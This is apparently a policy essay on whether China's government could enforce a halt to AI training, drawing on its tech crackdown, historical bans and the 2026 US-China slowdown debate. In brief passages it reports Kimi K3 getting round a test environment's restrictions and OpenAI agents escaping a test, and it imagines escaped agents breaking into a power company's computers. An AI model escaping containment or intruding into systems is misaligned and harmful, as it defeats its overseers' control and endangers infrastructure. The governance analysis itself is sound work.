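Many people think Beijing could stop AI mainly because of its campaign against internet companies. The campaign began with Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which was about to raise some $37 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators intervened in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, and the sale was called off within hours. The following April, the competition regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and the company accepted the fine the same day.

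The ride-hailing company Didi was less obedient at first. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that regulators had suggested it delay its American share listing, but Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021. The Cyberspace Administration announced an investigation on 2 July, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, although existing users could keep using it. Didi left the New York exchange within a year. Its case suggests that a Chinese company will obey a public order even if it has ignored an informal suggestion.

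In July 2021 the government went further and banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. Singer and Sheehan cite this as evidence that Beijing was willing to destroy industries worth tens of billions of dollars. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people that year. The ban was much less effective at eliminating tutoring itself than at eliminating large companies. Many parents still wanted tutors, and some teachers carried on secretly in private homes, often at higher prices.

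The campaign was expensive. Alibaba's share price fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022, although pandemic lockdowns and a weak economy contributed. At first Beijing could afford such losses, because the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. Growth then fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

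Singer and Sheehan attribute the change of course to the economic slowdown and to the shock of ChatGPT, which showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind. The economy probably mattered more. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, Vice Premier Liu He promised to end the campaign against the platforms soon. By February 2025 Xi was meeting technology executives in Beijing, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

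The crackdown shows that Beijing can make its largest companies accept enormous losses, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing could stop them from training models. Regulators could see whether Ant had sold its shares or whether Didi's app was in app stores, but a training run has no customers and looks much like other work in a data centre. Beijing also regarded private tutoring as harmful, whereas its latest five-year plan promotes AI throughout.

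### A cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan find that since 2017, Beijing has loosened its control over AI and encouraged growth when it felt behind in technology, then tightened control again when it felt strong.

| Period | How Beijing saw its own AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2017 to early 2020** | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
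| **2020 to late 2022** | Level with America or ahead in some areas | Strong recovery in 2021 | Crackdown and rules for algorithms |
| **Late 2022 to early 2025** | Behind after ChatGPT | Weak | Softer rules, more help for companies |
| **Since early 2025** | Close to the frontier after DeepSeek | Still weak | Unclear |

The drafting of the Interim Measures shows how companies benefit when Chinese leaders think the country is behind in AI. The first draft, in April 2023, required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no developer could do. Scholars publicly criticised the draft, and Baidu lobbied against it in private. The final version, issued three months later, adopted many of their suggestions. The main economic planning agency signed it directly after the Cyberspace Administration, a sign that officials responsible for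 growth had gained influence over those responsible for control.

When Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025, China had both strong AI and a weak economy for the first time since 2017, so their pattern gave no clear forecast. Control has since tightened in several areas. China began requiring labels on AI-generated content that September, and the 2026 guidelines on agents and the draft export controls followed. In July 2026, new rules took effect for AI that imitates human companions. Beijing has so far not limited the scale of training, perhaps because such a limit would slow growth much more than a rule about labels.

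There are only four periods to compare, and technology and the economy mostly moved together in them, so nobody can be sure which drives the cycle. If confidence in technology does, Beijing would be least willing to restrain its companies while they trail American ones, and a slowdown agreement that kept China in second place would be especially hard to enforce there. A slowdown in AI development that let China catch up might make Beijing stricter with its developers.

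### Provinces and cities

Local officials want AI companies for the jobs, tax revenue and credit they bring. Their superiors judge them partly on economic growth, and many local governments are deep in debt. The government of Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, aims for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In July 2026 alone, Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft regulations to promote AI, and Wuhan proposed support for agents and AI devices. Beijing's city government, Anhui and Guangdong have announced programmes for general AI, though these mostly concern ordinary uses such as healthcare and traffic.

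Competition even affects registration. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises that the capital has more than 200 registered models, 30% of the national total. The city offers each company individual guidance and has cut the average wait to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Because Beijing promotes the number of models it registers, it is unlikely to look hard for reasons to refuse one.

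An order to stop training would give local officials a financial reason to hide violations. Suppose a city has borrowed two billion yuan to build a data centre and promised it to a local AI company. If the company stops training, the building stands half empty and the city still owes the money. The mayor could let training continue and report that the chips are only answering customers' questions, and few people in the city would have any reason to contradict the report.

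Local officials obey economically damaging orders when their careers depend on it. During the pandemic, the central government blamed local leaders for outbreaks, and officials shut down whole cities. Shanghai, the country's richest city, was locked down for about two months in 2022. But infections eventually show up in hospitals, while a training run might go unnoticed until someone released the model. To catch one earlier, Beijing would need inspectors who did not depend on the local government.

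### Published models and computers abroad

The Chinese state cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Brookings reports that people have downloaded Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones, and that developers from Japan to Africa build on them. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

Some of these models are capable enough to worry safety researchers. In August 2026 Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials know about the problem. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of non-binding guidelines. According to Mills, the third version, from September 2026, covers such models. Beijing could easily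 stop its companies from publishing new ones, because they publish them openly and under their own names.

Beijing has less control over the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. It can order Alibaba to stop a training run in Malaysia, because Alibaba's managers and most of its business are in China. But Beijing cannot cut off the electricity there or send in inspectors without Malaysia's consent. The draft export rules would make it easier for Chinese companies to run their own computing centres overseas.

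Washington could help to enforce a Chinese halt here. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei has already asked Washington to crack down on China's remote use of foreign data centres, to protect America's lead.

### What an order to stop training would take

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what a government would need to do to restrain AI development. The government would need to ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power and monitor chips to enforce the ban. It would also need to restrict research that lets developers do more with less computing power, or train one model across many small sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also calls for technical limits, traceable chips and a regulator with the authority to act.

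China's leaders already have the authority to act, and the Emergency Response Law gives them a system for dealing with disasters. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But Zhang and colleagues think China's arrangements for preventing an AI catastrophe during research and development are underdeveloped.

Beijing has no public system for tracing chips. If it limited the size of training runs, its need for such a system would depend on the limit. Suppose the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days, so a company would need about 32,000 of them to reach the limit in that time. They would use about 45 megawatts. A company that could wait a year would need only 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, less than a two-thousandth of China's total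 data-centre capacity. The grid company would know about the building, but many others would look similar to it.

Inspectors would therefore have to visit data centres and check what the chips were being used for, and few Chinese officials are trained to do that. The ban on new research methods would be even harder to enforce, because an engineer can test an idea on a handful of chips. The army's laboratories would stop only if the leadership included them in the order, and foreigners would find that very hard to confirm.

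Beijing could probably stop the largest known training runs within days, because only a few companies can afford them and their managers remember how regulators punished Ant and Didi. Building a system to find smaller or hidden runs would take months or years. Stopping the largest known runs may be enough for a short halt after an accident, but a halt lasting years would also require finding the others.

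### What Washington could do

An American president who wanted to stop a training run quickly would have to stretch a law written for another purpose.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders first and decide who gets scarce materials. In 2023 Biden used it to make companies report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a requirement Trump cancelled in January 2025. A president could try to use the act to direct chips away from AI laboratories. But Congress passed it to increase production for national defence, so the companies would have a good argument that it does not allow an order to produce less.

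Export law might be more useful. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, and many researchers at American laboratories are foreign. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those restrictions have since ended, but they show how an administration could disrupt an AI company without a new law. Another act lets the president block transactions in an emergency, but it would be a poor fit for an American company training a model in the United States, because the threat must come largely from abroad and foreign interests must be involved.

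Responsibility for overseeing AI is also divided in both countries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution clearly controls model testing or release decisions. A June 2026 executive order began setting up classified cybersecurity tests, but companies can decline to take part. In China, at least eight bodies are involved, including the army.

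In one respect, American law reaches further into development than Chinese law. California requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control, and to report some dangerous incidents within 24 hours. New York has passed a similar law. Neither state can order a halt to training under these laws, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on one model. Still, a developer that ignored its published plan would be breaking the law, whereas the promises some Chinese companies have made to test their models are not legally binding.

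The difference between the two countries is largest in the first few weeks, when an American president would have to persuade the companies or expect a lawsuit. After that it shrinks, because both governments would need to find hidden training runs and neither has a system for that. America has some practical advantages, since its strongest models are mostly unpublished and much of its computing power belongs to a few large companies that must report to shareholders.

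Even a lawsuit might not defeat an emergency order immediately. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government held them for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize them. A president who halted training after a serious accident might get about as long, and would need to persuade Congress to pass a law in that time.

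## What happened when centralised states tried to stop a technology

Ming China gave up long sea voyages, Tokugawa Japan restricted guns, and the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons. More recently, China banned cryptocurrency mining and the gene editing of babies. We can judge each case by who ordered the stop, whether people obeyed, whether a rival gained by continuing, and how long the stop lasted.

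### Ming China's sea voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 seven Chinese fleets crossed the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He, some of them reaching east Africa. They had hundreds of ships and crews of up to 28,000, but the court stopped sending them after 1433.

The American geographer Jared Diamond made the end of China's ocean voyages the best-known example of a central government shutting down a technology. In *Disunity is strength* (Prospect, 1997), he explains that palace eunuchs had sponsored the fleets. When their opponents at court won a power struggle, they ended the voyages and dismantled the shipyards. One court ruled all of China, so nobody else could continue the voyages. In divided Europe, Columbus found a sponsor on his fifth try. Diamond thinks that if any of the first three rulers Columbus approached had governed the whole continent, Europe might never have colonised the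 Americas.

The court changed its mind several times before it ended the fleets, though Diamond attributes their end to a single decision. *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu, 2023) describes a long fight over money. The Yongle emperor paid for the fleets from the public treasury but left the proceeds with his eunuchs, so his officials bore the cost and got nothing back. In 1421 lightning burned down three new palace halls, and the emperor took this as a warning from Heaven and asked for criticism. He suspended the voyages after his officials attacked them, but he also jailed his critics and ordered another voyage in 1424. His son cancelled the voyages later that year, his grandson revived them in 1430, and the officials ended them for good after an eight-year-old came to the throne in 1435.

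In Siu's account, the emperors who sent out fleets controlled the court, while those who cancelled them depended on their officials. An emperor strong enough to stop the voyages by decree could also have kept paying for them, and the final stop came when the emperor was weak.

Historians also disagree about whether the voyages lost money. Everdell says in *A Global Mission Refused?*, a guide to the literature, that they brought in very little revenue, while Siu thinks they made a profit that the officials never saw.

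When the court ended Zheng He's voyages, it stopped only its own fleets. It had banned private voyages abroad since 1371, decades before Zheng He sailed, according to *Introduction: China and the East Asia Maritime Region*, and merchants increasingly broke that ban once the fleets were gone. Most of the smuggling cases in the court's records up to 1529 involved local officials or army officers. In 1567 the government gave in and legalised private sea trade. Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages* adds that Chinese merchants and migrants kept up trade across the South China Sea and the Indian Ocean after the state withdrew.

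When Ming China ended its ocean voyages, no rival was ready to take advantage. The Portuguese first reached India by sea in 1498, 63 years after the court stopped the voyages for the last time. The court was worried about the Mongols, who captured an emperor in 1449. The officials therefore gave up little that they valued at the time.

Even if Diamond is right about the Ming, his argument is discouraging for anyone who wants Beijing to stop AI. Ming China could end long voyages across a whole region because it governed the region. With AI, China is like Spain or Portugal, one of several states that can build it.

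### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan had some of the best firearms in the world in the late sixteenth century, but abandoned them after 1637 and went back to the sword for over 200 years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but did not see how it proved Perrin's further claim that a society can prosper without economic growth.

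Japanese historians have since rejected the story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their evidence. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned only 200. In 1745 the 955 households of a mountain district had 436 guns, which they used for hunting. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639. An order of 1588 required peasants to surrender all their weapons, but its main purpose was to reserve the wearing of swords for warriors. Enomoto suggests that Perrin's version appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

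The shogunate, Japan's military government, restricted the making of new guns. Gunsmiths needed the shogunate's approval for their sales, according to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026). At the main centre of production, it paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not look for unauthorised customers. In the city of Sakai, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer around 1700. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in the country, most of them old. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a more modern European design, from 1643, but never adopted it widely.

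Japan kept its guns but largely stopped improving them. This is closer to an AI slowdown than Perrin's account, in which Japan gave up guns. It was also easier than slowing AI would be, because the civil wars had ended and few people wanted better guns. It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the rules and how much from peace. Even then, villagers bought unregistered "hidden guns", and inspectors who found them usually added them to the register instead of punishing the owners.

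The arrival of four American warships in July 1853 made Japan's shogunate, which had restricted weapons for two centuries, start buying them. The ships, under Commodore Matthew Perry, entered the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with guns that Japan could not match. The shogunate lifted its ban on building large ships that same year. Regional lords were soon buying foreign rifles and cannon, and in 1868 some of them overthrew the shogunate. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, calls the fighting the country's first large-scale conflict in two centuries. Rearmament also had a domestic cause, as villagers had begun to treat their guns as weapons in the 1840s, when armed gangs were spreading in the countryside.

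### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. It already had nuclear weapons, and President Nixon's advisers saw little military use for germs. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. A British draft had provided for inspections, but the two superpowers removed that provision.

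The Soviet Union then enlarged its programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines. Milton Leitenberg, who spent more than a decade interviewing former Soviet weapons scientists, described the network in his testimony to the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). It had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, spread across three ministries and Biopreparat, and a large testing site. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the violation lasted nearly two decades.

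Soviet leaders may have cheated partly because they thought the Americans were cheating. A book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reveals that the US government deliberately fed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme in the late 1960s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. They also conclude that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because of such a belief, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

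But Leitenberg told Congress that the American deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. Both claims can be true if Soviet leaders had already decided to cheat and the false belief only made the programme bigger. The evidence is thin, because most of the scientists who later talked were too junior to know why the leadership made its decisions.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued for more than a decade. This case gives reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would frighten governments into restraint. A government that controls the news can hide an accident, or at least its cause, and avoid the public pressure that might follow.

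State control also kept the programme secret from other countries. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. When the United States and Britain complained the next year, Biopreparat helped to write the official denial, and its deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, delivered it to the foreign ministry. According to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, the deputy foreign minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

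Soviet leaders never gave an order to stop, so no official disobeyed one. The country that did stop was a democracy acting alone.

### Cryptocurrency mining in China

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner of each round earns new coins. In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining. Within weeks, provinces such as Sichuan and Inner Mongolia had ordered mines to close, and in September the central bank declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. The government objected to speculation in bitcoin, its use to move money abroad, and the electricity wasted on mining.

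The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at Cambridge University estimates each country's share of the computing power used for bitcoin mining:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2019** | 75.5% | 4.1% |
| **April 2021, just before the ban** | 46.0% | 16.8% |
| **August 2021, just after it** | 0% | 35.4% |
| **January 2022** | 21.1% | 37.8% |

China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the crackdown, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021), so the ban does not explain the whole decline. The figure of zero is also misleading. The estimates rely on miners' internet addresses, and some Chinese miners probably used foreign proxies to hide theirs until they felt safe, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*.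 Anyone using these figures to check the ban in August 2021 would have concluded that everyone was obeying it.

Bitcoin mining in China rebounded after the government banned it, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the rebound to covert mining. By January 2022, mining worldwide had recovered from the ban, and miners in China were doing about half as much as before it. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China's share of mining was still about 14%, the third largest in the world, partly because some inland regions had surplus cheap electricity.

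China's ban on Bitcoin mining made illegal mining more profitable. Bitcoin pays out a fixed number of coins, at that time about 900 a day, however many computers are mining. If 46% of the computing power disappears, the remaining miners share the same coins, and each earns about 85% more (1/0.54 = 1.85). This benefited miners in Texas and anyone in Sichuan who had secretly kept machines running.

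Even so, Beijing has kept the ban for more than five years while Americans took over first place in bitcoin mining. This is evidence against the view that no government will give up a lead in a technology to its main rival. But China's leaders were willing to give up this lead because they thought bitcoin mining was useless to the country, and they think AI is useful to it.

### Gene-edited babies

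In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but set no serious penalty. The authorities apparently learned of the births at the same time as the public, after *MIT Technology Review* exposed the project. Investigators later found that He had forged an ethical review and deliberately avoided supervision. A third edited child was born in 2019.

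In December 2019 a court convicted He and two of his colleagues, and sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. Since March 2021 implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Nobody is known to have produced another gene-edited baby, in China or elsewhere. He Jiankui left prison in 2022, opened a laboratory in Beijing and has talked of editing embryos again, this time to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

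China gives up very little by keeping this ban. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, many countries have similar bans, and no government believes it will lose a war if it doesn't edit embryos. Chinese researchers can still edit the genes of crops, and of patients whose children will not inherit the changes. The ban may become harder to keep. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that an American start-up, Preventive, had raised $30 million to work on editing embryos, with backing from OpenAI's Sam Altman. If rich foreigners could pay to have healthier children, Chinese parents would have a reason to want the same, and clinics would have a reason to offer it.

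### Rival governments and private profit

| Case | Who ordered the stop | Did people obey? | Did a rival gain by continuing? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ming voyages** | Officials, under a child emperor | The state's fleets stopped, but private traders kept sailing | Not for about 60 years | Yes, for the state's fleets |
| **Japanese guns** | The shogunate, which restricted production | Mostly | Not until 1853 | About 200 years |
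| **Soviet biological weapons** | Nobody, although the leaders signed a treaty | The leaders themselves broke the treaty | No, but some Soviet officials thought so | It never began |
| **Bitcoin mining in China** | The State Council | About half | Yes, mainly American miners | Partly |
| **Gene-edited babies** | Regulators, then the criminal law | He did not, but others apparently have | Not yet | So far |

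These results suggest that central control stops a technology when no rival gains from it, and fails or drives it underground when one does. Japan, gene-edited babies and bitcoin fit this pattern well. The Soviet case does not, because the Americans had already stopped. The Ming sea ban does not fit either, because smugglers ignored it even though no foreign power was overtaking China at sea.

Rival governments and private profit seem to have had different effects in these cases. A rival government's progress changes what leaders want, as it did in Japan after 1853, while private profit affects whether people obey them. Chinese bitcoin miners broke the ban to make money, and would have done so even if every mine in America had closed. Beijing remained committed to the ban because it did not care which country led the world in bitcoin.

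The Soviet case also suggests that leaders can act on progress they only imagine a rival has made. Soviet leaders may also have had a less innocent motive, which was to be the only ones with the weapon. A perfect inspection of American laboratories would have removed the first motive for cheating but strengthened the second.

None of the five cases combined both pressures to the degree that AI does. China's record on bitcoin and gene editing is therefore good evidence that Beijing can punish people and close large sites, but not that it would want to stop AI or that everyone would obey if it tried.

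### A small and selective sample

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and writers have mostly picked them because they are dramatic. Writers rarely devote books to bans that worked quietly or to technologies that officials discouraged before anyone had heard of them. Two of the five cases are also not really bans on a technology, since Ming China kept its merchant ships and Japan kept its guns.

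The Soviet suppression of genetics is an exception to this pattern. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and the Soviet Union closed genetics laboratories and dismissed their scientists. American farmers were already getting much larger harvests from hybrid maize, so a rival was clearly gaining. The suppression still lasted until about 1964, although physicists sheltered some geneticists in their own institutes, because Lysenko's patrons did not believe they were giving anything up. A centralised state can hold back a valuable science for years if its leaders underestimate it, and there may be nobody able to correct them.

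AI is worth far more than anything these governments tried to stop. Bitcoin miners worldwide earned roughly $15 billion in 2021, while the four largest American spenders on AI plan to invest more than forty times as much in 2026. The shogunate could afford to pay its gunsmiths for doing nothing, but Beijing would find it much harder to compensate Alibaba, DeepSeek and every city that has borrowed money for a data centre.

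A large AI project is easier to find than a bitcoin mine but harder to identify. Mining computers work independently, so their owner can scatter them across warehouses and small power stations, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of connected chips. But an inspector who finds a bitcoin machine knows what it is for, because it can do nothing except mine. The equipment in an AI data centre, like that in a Biopreparat factory, also has legitimate uses. Outsiders can also tell from the bitcoin network roughly how much computing power is mining at any moment, which is how they could see in the summer of 2021 that about half had vanished. There is no similar public measure of how much of the world's computing power is training new models.

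AI differs from these earlier cases most in speed. Ming China had about 60 years before Europeans arrived by sea, and Japan had two centuries before Perry. A country that stopped developing AI today could fall behind a rival within months, but it could also restart much faster. Japan needed years to import modern weapons and learn to use them, while a laboratory that had kept its chips and engineers could resume training within days. A halt is therefore less risky for the government that orders it, but its rival has less reason to trust that the halt will last.

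## How Washington and Beijing answered the calls to slow down

In most of these earlier cases, the people who profited from a technology wanted to continue with it. But in September 2026, less than two weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, the heads of several leading American AI companies called for their own industry to slow down. The two governments' replies are mainly evidence of what each wanted, because neither tested its control over its companies by ordering them to stop.

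### Washington's answer

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress at home and a "speed limit" agreed with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Altman told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety, Forlini reports.

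Trump rejected the calls to slow down and gave two different reasons. On a trip to Ireland, he said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September, he phoned Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference and put the call on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that the companies' fears were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. The same day, he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

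The remark about winning fits the argument that rivalry prevents restraint, but the one about a hoax doesn't, because a president who sees no danger has no reason to slow down even if China has already stopped.

Trump and his allies also questioned the AI companies' motives, though they disagreed about what they were. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, thought the rules would protect those leaders from newer rivals. Sacks said a company frightened by its own unreleased models was free to slow down, and told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

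Two other senior Republicans cited China. On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they make, but that America had to stay ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes both from Reuters. Johnson's statement is the clearest official version of the argument that rivalry rules out a halt. But Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, so Johnson was rejecting a much more severe measure than Amodei had proposed.

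The administration does restrain AI when it believes there is a specific danger. Garekar notes that it restricted two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks in June because it feared that users could bypass their safeguards against hacking. Leaders in Congress agreed in September that something should be done, but had no firm plan.

### Who spoke for Beijing

News reports have often run together the words of China's Foreign Ministry, a state-backed newspaper and the experts whom that newspaper interviewed.

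Only the Foreign Ministry spoke for the Chinese government. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. In the quoted parts of his answer, Guo doesn't mention the pace of development, and he rejects Amodei's portrayal of China more clearly than he rejects a slowdown.

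The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from an editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that often takes a harder line than Chinese diplomats. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the editorial accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global rule-making. The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so even this hostile reply treated loss of control as a real danger.

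The source of a third statement is less certain. Stan cites the Global Times as reporting that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. But the newspaper's longer reports of 16 and 18 September quote the Foreign Ministry at length and no commerce official, so the remark may have come from someone else.

The experts mostly doubted the companies' sincerity. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that American firms wanted everyone else to slow down while they carried on. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the leading firms were trying to turn a short-term lead into permanent rules. He noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a record share sale, and suggested that talk of a slowdown would let the company present weak revenue growth as responsible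 behaviour.

A few experts wanted more cooperation. Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, said that no country could handle AI's problems alone and that the major economies had to coordinate. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar view, that even the winner of a race could not escape the dangers. Neither called for slower development.

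### How much the demand about chips explains

In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also asked for action against smuggling, China's use of foreign data centres, and distillation. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Amodei wanted both countries to slow down while America cut off the resources China needs to develop AI.

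Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, made the best version of this objection. Amodei accepts that a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation, but he openly wants to widen America's lead over China. Triolo writes in *Fortune* that Xi did want a serious discussion of the safety of frontier models. The two governments had not yet agreed on basic matters such as which models to test.

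The demand about chips explains the Cold War language well, since the editorial attacked "technological barriers". But several of the objections do not depend on it. Chinese analysts argued that costly tests and audits would favour large American companies over newer ones, much as Sacks did. Chinese commentators had also distrusted American motives in July, when the planned talks between the governments became public. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that China did not need American permission to speed up or slow down its investments. He described AI as Xi's once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power. If Chen is right, Xi might refuse a slowdown even in exchange for chips.

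Beijing's behaviour in November also suggests that chips were not the only problem. Washington tightened its chip export rules again three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Xi still asked for cooperation on AI safety. But the rules may still stop Beijing from accepting limits, because a country that is short of chips has more to lose by promising not to use the ones it has.

### The September summit

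The two governments had planned to discuss AI well before Amodei wrote his essay. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported the plan on 21 July, with the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection expected to top the agenda. The summit is therefore weak evidence of whether the companies' appeal worked.

Trade negotiators held preparatory talks on the weekend before the summit. Bessent called the talks on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes candid and constructive exchanges during consultations on the economy and trade. Putting AI on the trade agenda brought it to the attention of senior officials, but they also had tariffs and farm exports to discuss.

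Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then announced the results, the White House in a fact sheet that Berkowitz summarises and China through its state news agency, Xinhua:

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| **Name for the technology** | "Super intelligence", which both sides had supposedly agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| **Dialogue** | On risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November | To exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
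| **Incidents** | A channel between the two governments | A communication channel |
| **Limits on development** | None | None |

The two accounts agree on everything except the name, although Washington had reported an agreement on that too.

Neither government offered to slow down. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

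An incident channel could still prevent a war. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government. Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident and help Chinese engineers stop it. But Washington can only report what it knows, and in July OpenAI took days longer than its victim to work out what had happened. Beijing would also have to trust the message, because a government that had ordered a real attack could send the same one.

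Berkowitz points out that nobody had defined which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### November in Shenzhen

In a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue would also help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation their main theme and manage their differences, as the broadcaster Phoenix reported in *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜*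 (2026).

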